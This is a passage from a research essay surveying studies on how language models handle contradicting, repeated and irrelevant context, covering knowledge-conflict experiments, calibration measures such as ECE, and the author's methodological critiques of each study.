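Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the difference directly, with a truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. The top 100 of the two rankings had only 12 features in common. They then removed features from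 the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading about five times as much as the shared features did, but had less effect on the answers. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the changes do not come from a general breakdown. Removing the probe's direction entirely changed 18% of the answers, so the direction does affect them, but the features most aligned with it are mostly not the ones responsible. The result comes from one layer of one model that was instructed to deceive.

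There is only partial evidence that models use truth directions under context. Adarsh and colleagues averaged over statements to get one truth direction per dataset and pushed activations along it. This reversed nearly all answers in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, and between 11% and 100% in Qwen, depending on the dataset, so the direction can control the output. It is less clear whether the turn that a context produces in the direction also controls the output, because θ correlated only weakly with changes in the model's output probabilities. Relative magnitude correlated more strongly, at 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers, but only on some datasets.

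## Contradicting evidence, coherent and incoherent

When a context contradicts what a model has learned, the model's answer shows which of the two it followed. The result depends heavily on how researchers produce the contradicting text. In early experiments, they edited true passages, and models often kept their learned answers. Later researchers had a model write new passages, and most models then answered according to the passage.

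### Swapping a name

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used software to edit passages. If the answer to a question was a person, place, organisation, date or number, the software replaced every mention of it in the passage with another answer of the same kind, drawn at random from the same dataset. In a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

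The main model was T5, a Google model that they trained further to answer questions from passages. They counted only questions that T5 got right with the original passage, and computed

memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute. After training on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia, T5 had a ratio of 29.5% on the questions it had trained on. On new questions with familiar answers the ratio was 27.1%, and on questions whose answers had not appeared in that training it was only 1.5%. On familiar material it also rose with size, from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on what they have memorized.

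The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither name. T5 rarely gave the substitute more than half of the time, and on Natural Questions it gave the original at most 20% of the time. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the remaining answers and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. As a control, they replaced a name with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This contradicts nothing, yet T5 gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of the disruption therefore comes from editing the passage at all.

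They checked how the edit affected the text, and the loss was modest. They judged 84% of the swapped passages fluent, against 98% of the originals, and human readers picked out the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, against 91% of the originals. They also made absurd swaps, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven, and found only 16% of those fluent. When a name replaced a date or number in a familiar passage, T5 went back to the original answer at least 83% of the time. Incoherence may not be the only cause. The swap also damages relevance, because an organisation is not an answer to a question that asks for a date.

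Part of the reluctance came from training T5 on passages retrieved by a search system, many of which lacked the answer. The ratio was higher when retrieval was worse. When Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

### The same contradiction, written afresh

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped passages were too incoherent to change models' answers. They gave eight models both swapped passages and new ones. To create the new ones, they had a model answer a question from memory and write a passage supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer, the correct one if the model had been wrong, and told ChatGPT to write realistic evidence for it, inventing content if necessary.

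One of their questions asks for the capital of the Kingdom of France. The first and last passages below abridge theirs, and the middle one applies the name swap to the first. (Néma is a town in Mauritania.)

| Version | Passage |
|---|---|
| From the model's memory | Paris became the capital of the Kingdom of France because of its central location. It had been a royal and political centre since medieval times. |
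| Name swapped | Néma became the capital of the Kingdom of France because of its central location. It had been a royal and political centre since medieval times. |
| Written afresh | Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, as the French government's website shows. The royal palace and the seat of government are there. |

A classifier judged whether each of the two passages supported its answer, and the researchers dropped the question if either did not. The classifier agreed with their own judgement on 99% of 200 examples. They also showed each model the passage it had written from memory and dropped the question if the model then changed its answer, since that suggested it had no firm answer to contradict. Of the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, 7,947 remained for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

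When a swapped passage was the only evidence, the models tended to keep their learned answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. When the only evidence was a written passage, they tended to adopt the passage's answer instead. The next table gives the memorization ratio, in percent, when two contradicting passages were the only evidence, excluding "uncertain" answers.

| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
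|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 44.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 32.1 |

On simple facts, most of these models followed the contradicting evidence more than nine times in ten. On StrategyQA's multi-step questions, the two Vicuna models followed it much less often.

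The same models received both kinds of passage, so the difference in their predictions must come from the passages. This refutes the earlier conclusion, at least as a general claim about language models, because the earlier result came from a side effect of the edit.

I am less sure that the side effect was a loss of coherence. Xie and colleagues give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", after which ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. That sentence is internally consistent, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the monument. It also still contains the word "Washington". The entrainment experiments found that any word in the context becomes more likely as an answer, so this swap left a cue for the old answer in the prompt. The swapped passage about Néma has no such cue and reads as smoothly as the original. Name swaps probably vary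 a lot in how much of the old answer they leave behind.

The checks don't measure coherence either. One written passage passed them despite saying that snow is black because its crystals reflect all colours equally, which gives it a white appearance. The model still answered white. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite a written passage, and attributed 34 to ambiguity, to common sense, as with the snow, or to questions that give the answer away, such as which sport was played at EuroBasket 1953.

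Two of their smaller experiments are more informative about coherence. The evidence for a StrategyQA answer consists of several facts, which they normally merged into one passage. When they split up the evidence that ChatGPT had favoured and left the opposing evidence whole, ChatGPT switched to the opposing side in 38.2% of cases. Because the facts stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that presenting them as a single text affects ChatGPT's answer, although splitting also changes the layout and the number of items.

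In the other experiment, ChatGPT chose between a passage supporting its learned answer and a passage contradicting it. It adopted the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare statement of its answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. A bare statement is hardly incoherent, so supporting detail, or length alone, must also affect the choice. Cutting down the passage for the learned answer made almost no difference.

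As a control, ChatGPT was given one irrelevant passage and told to go by the information provided. It kept its learned answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Dropping a learned answer is therefore poor evidence that a passage has persuaded the model, so one has to count how often the model adopts the passage's answer.

How often a model follows the evidence also depends on the instruction, including for newer models, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without the wording of the prompt. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave 200 PopQA questions, each with a false document, to eight model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed it 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true answer. The study also compared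 a prompt that presents the document as a source the user has found with one that tells the model to rely on its own knowledge. On obscure facts, the same model gave opposite answers to these two prompts in about a fifth of cases.

### Similarity, completeness and style

If models prefer written passages, the next question is why. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) paired a Wikipedia passage with one that a model had generated for the question, and kept only the pairs in which one passage led to the right answer and the other did not. They matched the average lengths of the two kinds of passage to within 3%. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly when the generated passage was the correct one, and 18% when the Wikipedia passage was.

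GPT-3.5 favored generated passages over Wikipedia passages even when neither matched its prior knowledge. Because a model generates a passage from its own memory, agreement with that memory could have explained the preference. Tan and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the model's answer without a passage differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the Wikipedia passage's answer 13%, and its original answer about 1%.

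Tan and colleagues then considered how similar each passage was to the question. Generated passages share more words with the question than Wikipedia passages do. On TriviaQA, the average overlap was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for Wikipedia, on a scale from 0 to 1. One question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the German defences known as the Siegfried Line. The generated passage repeats most of the question in its first sentence and gives the wrong answer, "Westwall". The Wikipedia passage gives the correct name, the Hindenburg Line, only in its third sentence. The larger this gap in similarity, the more the models favoured the generated passage, but this is only a correlation. Tan and colleagues tried to vary similarity directly, but found it hard to get a model to write a passage that answers a question without resembling it.

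The Westwall passage also shows that generated text can be incoherent. It places the line in the First World War but dates its construction to between 1936 and 1940.

Completeness was easier to manipulate. Wikipedia passages in these systems are usually chunks of about 100 words, which often start or stop mid-sentence. Tan and colleagues therefore made three kinds of generated passage of about the same length. One was complete, one was a longer text cut off at the end of a sentence, and one was cut off at the word limit, even mid-sentence. They kept only the questions to which all three were about equally similar. The generated passage was always wrong. The table, calculated from their results, gives the percentage of answers that came from the generated passage, out of all answers that came from either passage.

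| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88 | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Stops after a sentence | 74 | 63 | 79 | 64 |
| Stops mid-sentence | 74 | 61 | 78 | 64 |

An incomplete last sentence makes little difference. A complete text does better than the opening of a longer one in all four columns, though only slightly for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where the comparison covers only 181 questions. But a complete 100-word text also makes its whole case in the space a longer text uses for its introduction, so the two differ in content as well as completeness. The models still preferred generated text after its ending was removed, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

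In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used real web pages on contested yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They paired each page extract with others that took the opposite side, presented each pair in both orders, and told the model to use only the text provided. An extract's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

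They then edited the extracts for "yes" and measured the win rates again. Some edits were meant to change relevance, the simplest being a line added at the top saying that the text was about the question. Others changed style, for instance by adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective, technical or confident. To control for the effect of editing itself, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits mostly made no difference or lowered them.

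The line at the top is the most striking case because it adds no evidence, though the control sits at the end of the text, so position is a small confound. Other edits are less clean; one strengthened the evidence itself by adding a sentence that made the text's answer obvious. Wan and colleagues checked their edits by measuring the longest run of words that a text shared with the question. This run averaged 6.9 words with the line at the top and 2.0 to 2.5 after style edits. Stuffing a text with keywords gave only 2.5, so that edit barely registered on their measure.

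One of the "style" edits is better described as adding irrelevant but cohesive text. It scattered six sentences through the extract that were about its general topic but did not bear on the question. There was no sign that this edit, or any other in the "style" group, made a page more convincing, so adding material on the same subject does not seem to help by itself.

### Repetition as false corroboration

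Real searches return more than two documents, and several may repeat a single source, in which case their agreement provides no extra evidence. In the formula for Kahneman and Tversky's two tests, a paraphrase is a second test with a correlation of 1 to the first, so it adds nothing to the prediction.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this allowance. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. Two models labelled which side each document took. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed it. These were distinct documents in one condition and rewordings of a single document by a GPT-4o model in the other.

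| Model | Answer changed, distinct (%) | Answer changed, reworded (%) | Distinct documents needed | Rewordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the questions on which the answer changed. In all four models, repeating one argument changed more answers than giving several. With 200 questions, the gaps are about 1.4 to 2.6 standard errors if one treats the two conditions as separate samples, so the agreement among the models is more convincing than any single row. Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have heard it before.

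I doubt that the experiment establishes this much. A question has on average only 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no", whereas a model can reword a document any number of times. Unless the comparison was limited to questions with enough distinct documents, they would often run out well before ten. The answer could then change late only with rewordings, which would produce the observed pattern of fewer changes with distinct documents and fewer documents needed for the changes that did happen.

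The two conditions also differ in who wrote the text. The distinct documents are web extracts, and the labelling models rated three quarters of them as weak evidence. One document used against the diamond industry's contribution to development is an entry from a list of references. The rewordings are clean prose written by a language model, which models may favour for the reasons Tan and colleagues examined. Llama's results hint that something besides repetition affects the answers. With only one or two documents, distinct ones changed more answers than rewordings did, and repetition can't explain the difference when there is only one document. Rewording the distinct documents too, and using equal numbers of each kind, would remove both problems.

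The more modest claim still holds, because rewordings of a single argument were at least as persuasive as several separate arguments. A model that properly discounted repetition would not have been swayed further after the first rewording. Models also respond to the number of documents on each side. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its learned answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept the answer 65% of the time. Adding a second contradicting passage reduced this to 50%.

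Repeating a claim has less effect on a model's answer when the prompt also contains opposing evidence. When Naphade started with one document on each side, it took more evidence to change the models' answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the opposing evidence weakened the effect of distinct documents less than that of rewordings, though in smaller models rewordings sometimes still had more effect than distinct documents. Llama-3.1-70B was also slightly more likely (3.5%) to keep its answer if the supporting document came first, but in experiments by Xie and colleagues, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-7B favoured whichever evidence came last.

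Naphade also reports that larger models change their answers less, which would match what Longpre and colleagues found with T5, but the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. A curve fitted to ten models gives an average shift in the probability of "yes" of about 0.12 for a model with 70 billion parameters, while the figure for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.0074. The smaller figure is almost exactly the difference between that model's average probabilities with and without documents (0.688 and 0.681), in which shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel out.

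### What else changes when a model writes the passage

A written passage about Néma differs from a swapped one in several ways. It states the answer in the words of the question, cites an official source, adds supporting detail and contains no trace of Paris. Any of these could make a model more likely to follow it, whether or not it is more coherent. The web-page edits suggest that wording matters and citing sources does not, but those edits were tested on contested questions with evidence on both sides, and a single false passage about a capital city may work differently.

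Model-written prose may also be easier for a model to process. Wan and colleagues found that Llama-2 slightly favoured text that was predictable to another language model. Most of the models Tan and colleagues tested had the strongest preference for passages they had written.

Filtering also creates a selection problem. For Vicuna-33B, it removed half of the PopQA questions that had passed every earlier check, because ChatGPT's passage did not clearly support the contradicting answer. For the remaining questions, that answer was easy to argue for and perhaps easy to believe.

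Two easy controls would help. The first would replace "Néma" in the written passage with the name of a third town. Longpre and colleagues made the same edit, but here the passage would contain no trace of Paris to reveal the old answer. If models followed the edited passage as readily as the unedited one, swapping names would not in itself make them less likely to follow a passage. The second control would shuffle the sentences of the written passage, which disturbs its coherence but keeps every claim.

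Name swaps are still in use. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) used them to make some of the conflicting passages in their benchmark, *CUB*, and chose substitutes that would keep the text coherent. They used the benchmark to compare seven techniques for making models rely more, or less, on their context. Many did better on simple synthetic passages than on naturally occurring ones.

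## Confidence under relevant and irrelevant evidence

Kahneman and Tversky found that consistent evidence makes people more confident even when it predicts less well. Testing whether language models show the same effect requires measuring their confidence separately from their accuracy.

### Three measures and one error

Besides the probability that a model gives to its answer (token probability) and the number it writes when asked (stated confidence), experimenters can measure confidence by agreement among samples. They ask the question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and take the share of the most common answer, so eight "Europe"s out of ten make 0.8. (To get the token probability of an answer with several tokens, they multiply the probabilities.)

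These measures can give different results. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, had a model classify 200 commentaries on financial markets. Classifications based on the probabilities of its phrases were right 88.5% of the time, and those based on the probabilities it printed were right 81.5%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that token probability and stated confidence each helped to predict whether a model would decline to answer. Stated confidence was worse than token probability for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

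A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Experimenters sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compute

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose that a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 28 are right. It is overconfident by 0.15 in the first group and underconfident by 0.10 in the second, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Its average confidence (0.78) is only 0.05 above its accuracy (0.73), because the two errors partly cancel in the averages. The ECE can never be smaller than that gap.

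### What irrelevant evidence should do

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested models against Bayesian epistemology, a theory that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* if it makes *H* more probable and disconfirms *H* if it makes it less probable. It is irrelevant if

*P*(*H* | *E*, θ) = *P*(*H* | θ),

where θ is everything the believer already knew. By this standard, the passage about honey should leave the probability of "Europe" exactly where it was.

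Kim and colleagues took questions from SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and GSM8K, all of which come with a passage or worked solution that supports the answer. They turned this material into several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Supporting | The original passage |
| Incomplete | About half of its sentences |
| Conflicting | Every sentence rewritten by GPT-4 to be false but on the subject |
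| Contradictory | The whole original, plus false versions of half its sentences |
| Irrelevant | The supporting passage of another question in the same dataset |
| Coincidental | A story in which someone reaches the right answer by luck |

In one coincidental passage, a visitor to a health fair suggests "coagulating" as the word for blood clotting because he remembers it from a film. For GSM8K, coincidental evidence is a solution with wrong steps but the correct final number.

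These are the results on SciQ, with stated confidence:

| Evidence | GPT-3.5: confidence | Accuracy | ECE | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Supporting | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Incomplete | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Contradictory | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
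| Coincidental | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Conflicting | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Supporting evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Coincidental evidence also raised accuracy, because it contains the answer, but the models stated slightly less confidence than with no evidence. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 got 97% right with coincidental evidence and stated an average confidence of 0.82, so its calibration error there comes from underconfidence.

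Conflicting evidence could also lower accuracy while raising confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 8% to 2% while its stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A false worked solution leads to a definite number, which seems to be why the model was sure of that number.

In a second experiment, all the evidence contained the right answer but varied in quality (for example, a peer-reviewed study versus an anonymous blog post). Stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence but had no reliable effect on accuracy.

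### How far the models broke the rule

Irrelevant evidence lowered stated confidence in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and token probability in all six. Both measures fell by about 0.06 on average, and accuracy fell by about 6 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow the Bayesian rule for irrelevance.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests, because each test compares six pairs of averages, not the hundreds of questions behind them. The *p*-value is 0.059 for stated confidence and 0.012 for token probability. It is 0.37 for agreement among samples, but that result depends on one suspicious figure. The paper gives GPT-4o's average confidence on TriviaQA without evidence as 0.845, its accuracy as 0.945 and its ECE as 0.053. These can't all be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.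 If the confidence was really 0.945, the *p*-value would be about 0.03. The ECE figures for token probability have a similar problem. GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K without evidence is given as 0.777, but its average confidence (0.218) and accuracy (0.098) allow at most 0.316.

A bigger worry is that the prompt asks for the probability that the guess is correct "based on the given evidence". If the evidence is irrelevant, a low number is a reasonable reply even if the model would otherwise assign the answer a high probability. Results for a third model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, suggest that this wording matters a lot. The table gives its confidence without evidence and then with irrelevant evidence.

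| Dataset | Stated | Token probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.93 → 0.55 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| GSM8K | 0.99 → 0.55 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.71 |

Irrelevant passages sharply lowered Gemini's stated confidence but hardly changed the other two measures. On SciQ, the answers given with stated confidence were about as accurate with the passages (66%) as without them (65%). On TriviaQA, accuracy in the token-probability runs fell from 84% to 59%, while average confidence did not change. The same irrelevant passages can therefore make Gemini look much too cautious or much too sure, depending on the confidence measure.

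The experiment also doesn't match the rule, which is about a fixed hypothesis. Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ by 14 points, so on at least 14% of the questions, the confidences with and without that text are for different answers. Rises and falls on single questions also cancel in an average, so even an unchanged average would not prove that a model satisfies the rule.

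Dixon's study comes closer to testing the rule because it fixes the possible answers in advance and compares the probabilities of all of them. Adding one irrelevant administrative sentence moved about 5 percentage points of probability between answers in one small OpenAI model and 7 in another. Contradictory evidence moved 17 and 26 points, respectively. These figures are rough, with only 12 scenarios per model, but they suggest a small violation of the rule.

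### Irrelevant text from the same field and from another

Kim and colleagues considered two explanations for the effect of irrelevant text. The model might fail to detect that a passage is irrelevant when it comes from the same field as the question. Or it might treat the passage as noise, which interferes with its predictions. To test the first explanation, they replaced the irrelevant passages with text from a different field. They paired science and trivia questions with solutions to arithmetic problems, and arithmetic problems with trivia passages.

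Confidence, accuracy and calibration all moved closer to their no-evidence values but did not reach them. A solution about someone's shopping disturbed the models less on a question about amphibians than a passage about bacteria did. If noise alone caused the disturbance, the shopping solution should have disturbed them at least as much, so closeness of subject seems to matter, with noise explaining the remainder. Kim and colleagues take the trend as a sign that models might satisfy the Bayesian rule once the text is irrelevant enough.

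But the model may not be treating the passage as relevant. A passage from another science question contains many scientific terms, some of which could pass as answers to this question, whereas an arithmetic solution contains mostly numbers. A model that simply gives higher probability to words it has just read, as in the entrainment experiments, would therefore lose confidence and accuracy after same-field text. Changing the field also changed the format of the text and probably its length.

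Two further passages could separate these accounts. One would come from the same field as the question but contain no word that could answer it, and the other would come from a different field but have such a word added. The first should harm the model's predictions more if topical closeness misleads it, and the second should if competing answers mislead it.

A random document can be worse than one on the same subject as the question. Yeh and Li found that Gemma declined to answer more often after a random document. The prompts in Kim and colleagues' experiment demanded only a guess, which leaves little room for declining.

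### Unrelated documents in medical questions

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran a similar comparison on medical exam questions. They measured confidence with token probabilities, so the wording of a request for confidence could not affect the results. They gave nine models either no document, an explanation of the right answer, that explanation with two unrelated ones, or three unrelated ones. The unrelated explanations came from other questions in the same field.

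The researchers measure confidence as the probability of the model's preferred option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1. They report it separately for right and wrong answers. The table averages the two, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers, for four of the models on MedMCQA, a set of 2,206 questions with four options each. The documents came before the question in the prompt.

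| Model | Confidence: none | Answer-bearing | Three unrelated | Accuracy: none | Answer-bearing | Three unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 52% | 86% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 49% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 38% | 73% | 32% |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence, and that Phi and Qwen can identify whether a document relates to the answer. This is fair for Qwen2.5-14B but wrong for Phi-3.5, whose confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.85 after three useless documents while its accuracy stayed at 52%. Its calibration error rose from 5.6 to 33.7 points. Qwen2.5-72B's confidence rose slightly while its accuracy fell by 15 points.

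Llama-2-70B has the opposite fault. After the answer-bearing document it got 73% right with an average confidence of 0.50, so better evidence made its calibration worse. (Llama-3.1-70B scored 21% with any document, even one that explained the answer, which is below guessing. Its figures probably reflect trouble with the prompt format.)

The study has no random control, so it can't show whether Phi's rise required medical text or whether any text would have caused it.

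### Irrelevant text next to good evidence

Search systems usually return useful and useless documents together. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models one passage that supports the right answer, either alone or with two others that were irrelevant, on topic but unhelpful, or false. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages to specification.

Irrelevant passages raised the models' stated confidence, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found when the irrelevant passage was the only evidence. The irrelevant passages also worsened calibration and lowered AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 15.7% for a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Passages on the topic lowered AUROC less (by 4.6% and 10.7%), so here too, being closer to the topic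 did not make a passage more harmful.

The two results on stated confidence are compatible. An irrelevant passage on its own gives a model nothing to base an answer on, but when it appears beside a good passage, the model may take it as additional support. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that models draw false certainty from the sheer amount of information, but they did not test this by adding random words of the same length. They propose that a model's answer and confidence should stay the same when someone adds irrelevant passages, which restates the Bayesian rule. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples built around this and two related rules improved calibration.

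Newer reasoning models also behave as if irrelevant text made them more confident. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before maths problems. They cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" half as often. These changes may reflect greater confidence, but a long prompt could also make a model finish early for other reasons.

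### Confidence in a false passage

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compared three contexts for TriviaQA questions. The correct context was the original document or a summary of it. In the incorrect context, a language model had replaced every mention of the right answer with a wrong one. The irrelevant context was the document for another question, chosen for its low similarity. Across six models, irrelevant contexts lowered accuracy by 2 to 15 points. Incorrect contexts lowered it by much more in all but the smallest model. Llama-3-8B scored 71% with no context, 89% with the correct one, 58% with the irrelevant one and 36% with the incorrect one.

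They then asked whether a model's confidence shows which context it received. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the correct context had the higher score, averaged over four models.

| Measure | Correct above irrelevant | Correct above incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after answering | 66 | 20 |
| Stated confidence, without answering | 79 | 21 |
| Probability of the right answer | 77 | 85 |

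Stated confidence distinguishes a context that answers the question from one that doesn't, but mostly fails to distinguish a true answer from a false one. Ties count as failures, such as when a model writes "95" both times, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that models were more confident after the false document. The last row does not measure confidence, since a model that accepts a false document can assign a lower probability to the right answer and be just as confident in the answer it now gives.

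### Consistency alone

None of these studies varies internal consistency while keeping the text irrelevant. They use documents, worked solutions, an ordinary sentence and Shakespeare as irrelevant contexts, but never compare these with shuffled versions. They therefore don't test whether consistency alone raises a model's confidence, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test this directly. Takmaz and colleagues varied coherence and used probes to show that their models encode information about it, but they measured surprisal at a word in a story, not confidence in an answer.

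The closest test is Kim and colleagues' contradictory evidence, though it varies consistency in relevant text. They made supporting passages contradict themselves by adding false versions of half the sentences, and stated confidence fell by less than 0.02 on average. On SciQ, GPT-3.5 stated a confidence of 0.95 even when every true sentence had a false counterpart, and it still answered 84% of the questions correctly. If inconsistency affected these models as it affects people, one would expect to see the effect here. But the contradictory passages are also longer and still contain all the evidence for the right answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency.

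Adarsh and colleagues found that irrelevant but coherent text separated Llama's activations for true and false completions more than grammatical nonsense did, which is a faint hint in the other direction. A wider gap might make the model more confident, but they did not measure its confidence in an answer it had chosen itself.

A direct test would need only the question about Greece and three contexts of equal token length: the honey passage, the same passage with its words shuffled, and random dictionary words. The experimenter would record the probability of "Europe" after each context, and separately ask the model how likely the answer is to be true, without mentioning evidence. Under the Bayesian rule, the results should be the same with any of the three contexts as with none. If the model were more confident after the intact passage than after the shuffled one, but no more accurate,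 it would have something like the human illusion of validity.

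## Filler text that carries no information about the question

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model got different questions wrong with demonstrations than without them, although its accuracy hardly changed. Irrelevant text might do the same, so experimenters have to compare the answers one question at a time.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put invented words before exam questions, in a separate message. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, discarded any that are common in English, and kept 10,000. They then drew words at random from this vocabulary to make ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. A typical stretch is "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". This random control shares almost no words with the questions or answers, so contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour words already in the prompt, is an unlikely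 explanation for any effect.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA (both multiple choice), Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without filler and twice with each of the ten contexts, which also makes 20. The share of right answers estimates the model's probability of getting that question right. The change for question *i* is

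Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ₀,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the probability of a right answer after context *j*, *s*ᵢ₀ is the probability without filler, and *M* is the number of contexts. Zhang and colleagues then compute two measures over all *N* questions:

instability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(1/*m*) × (sum of the *m* lowest Δᵢ),

where *m* is 10% of *N*. In an invented example with five questions, the worst tail can be the single worst question:

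| Question | Without filler | With filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
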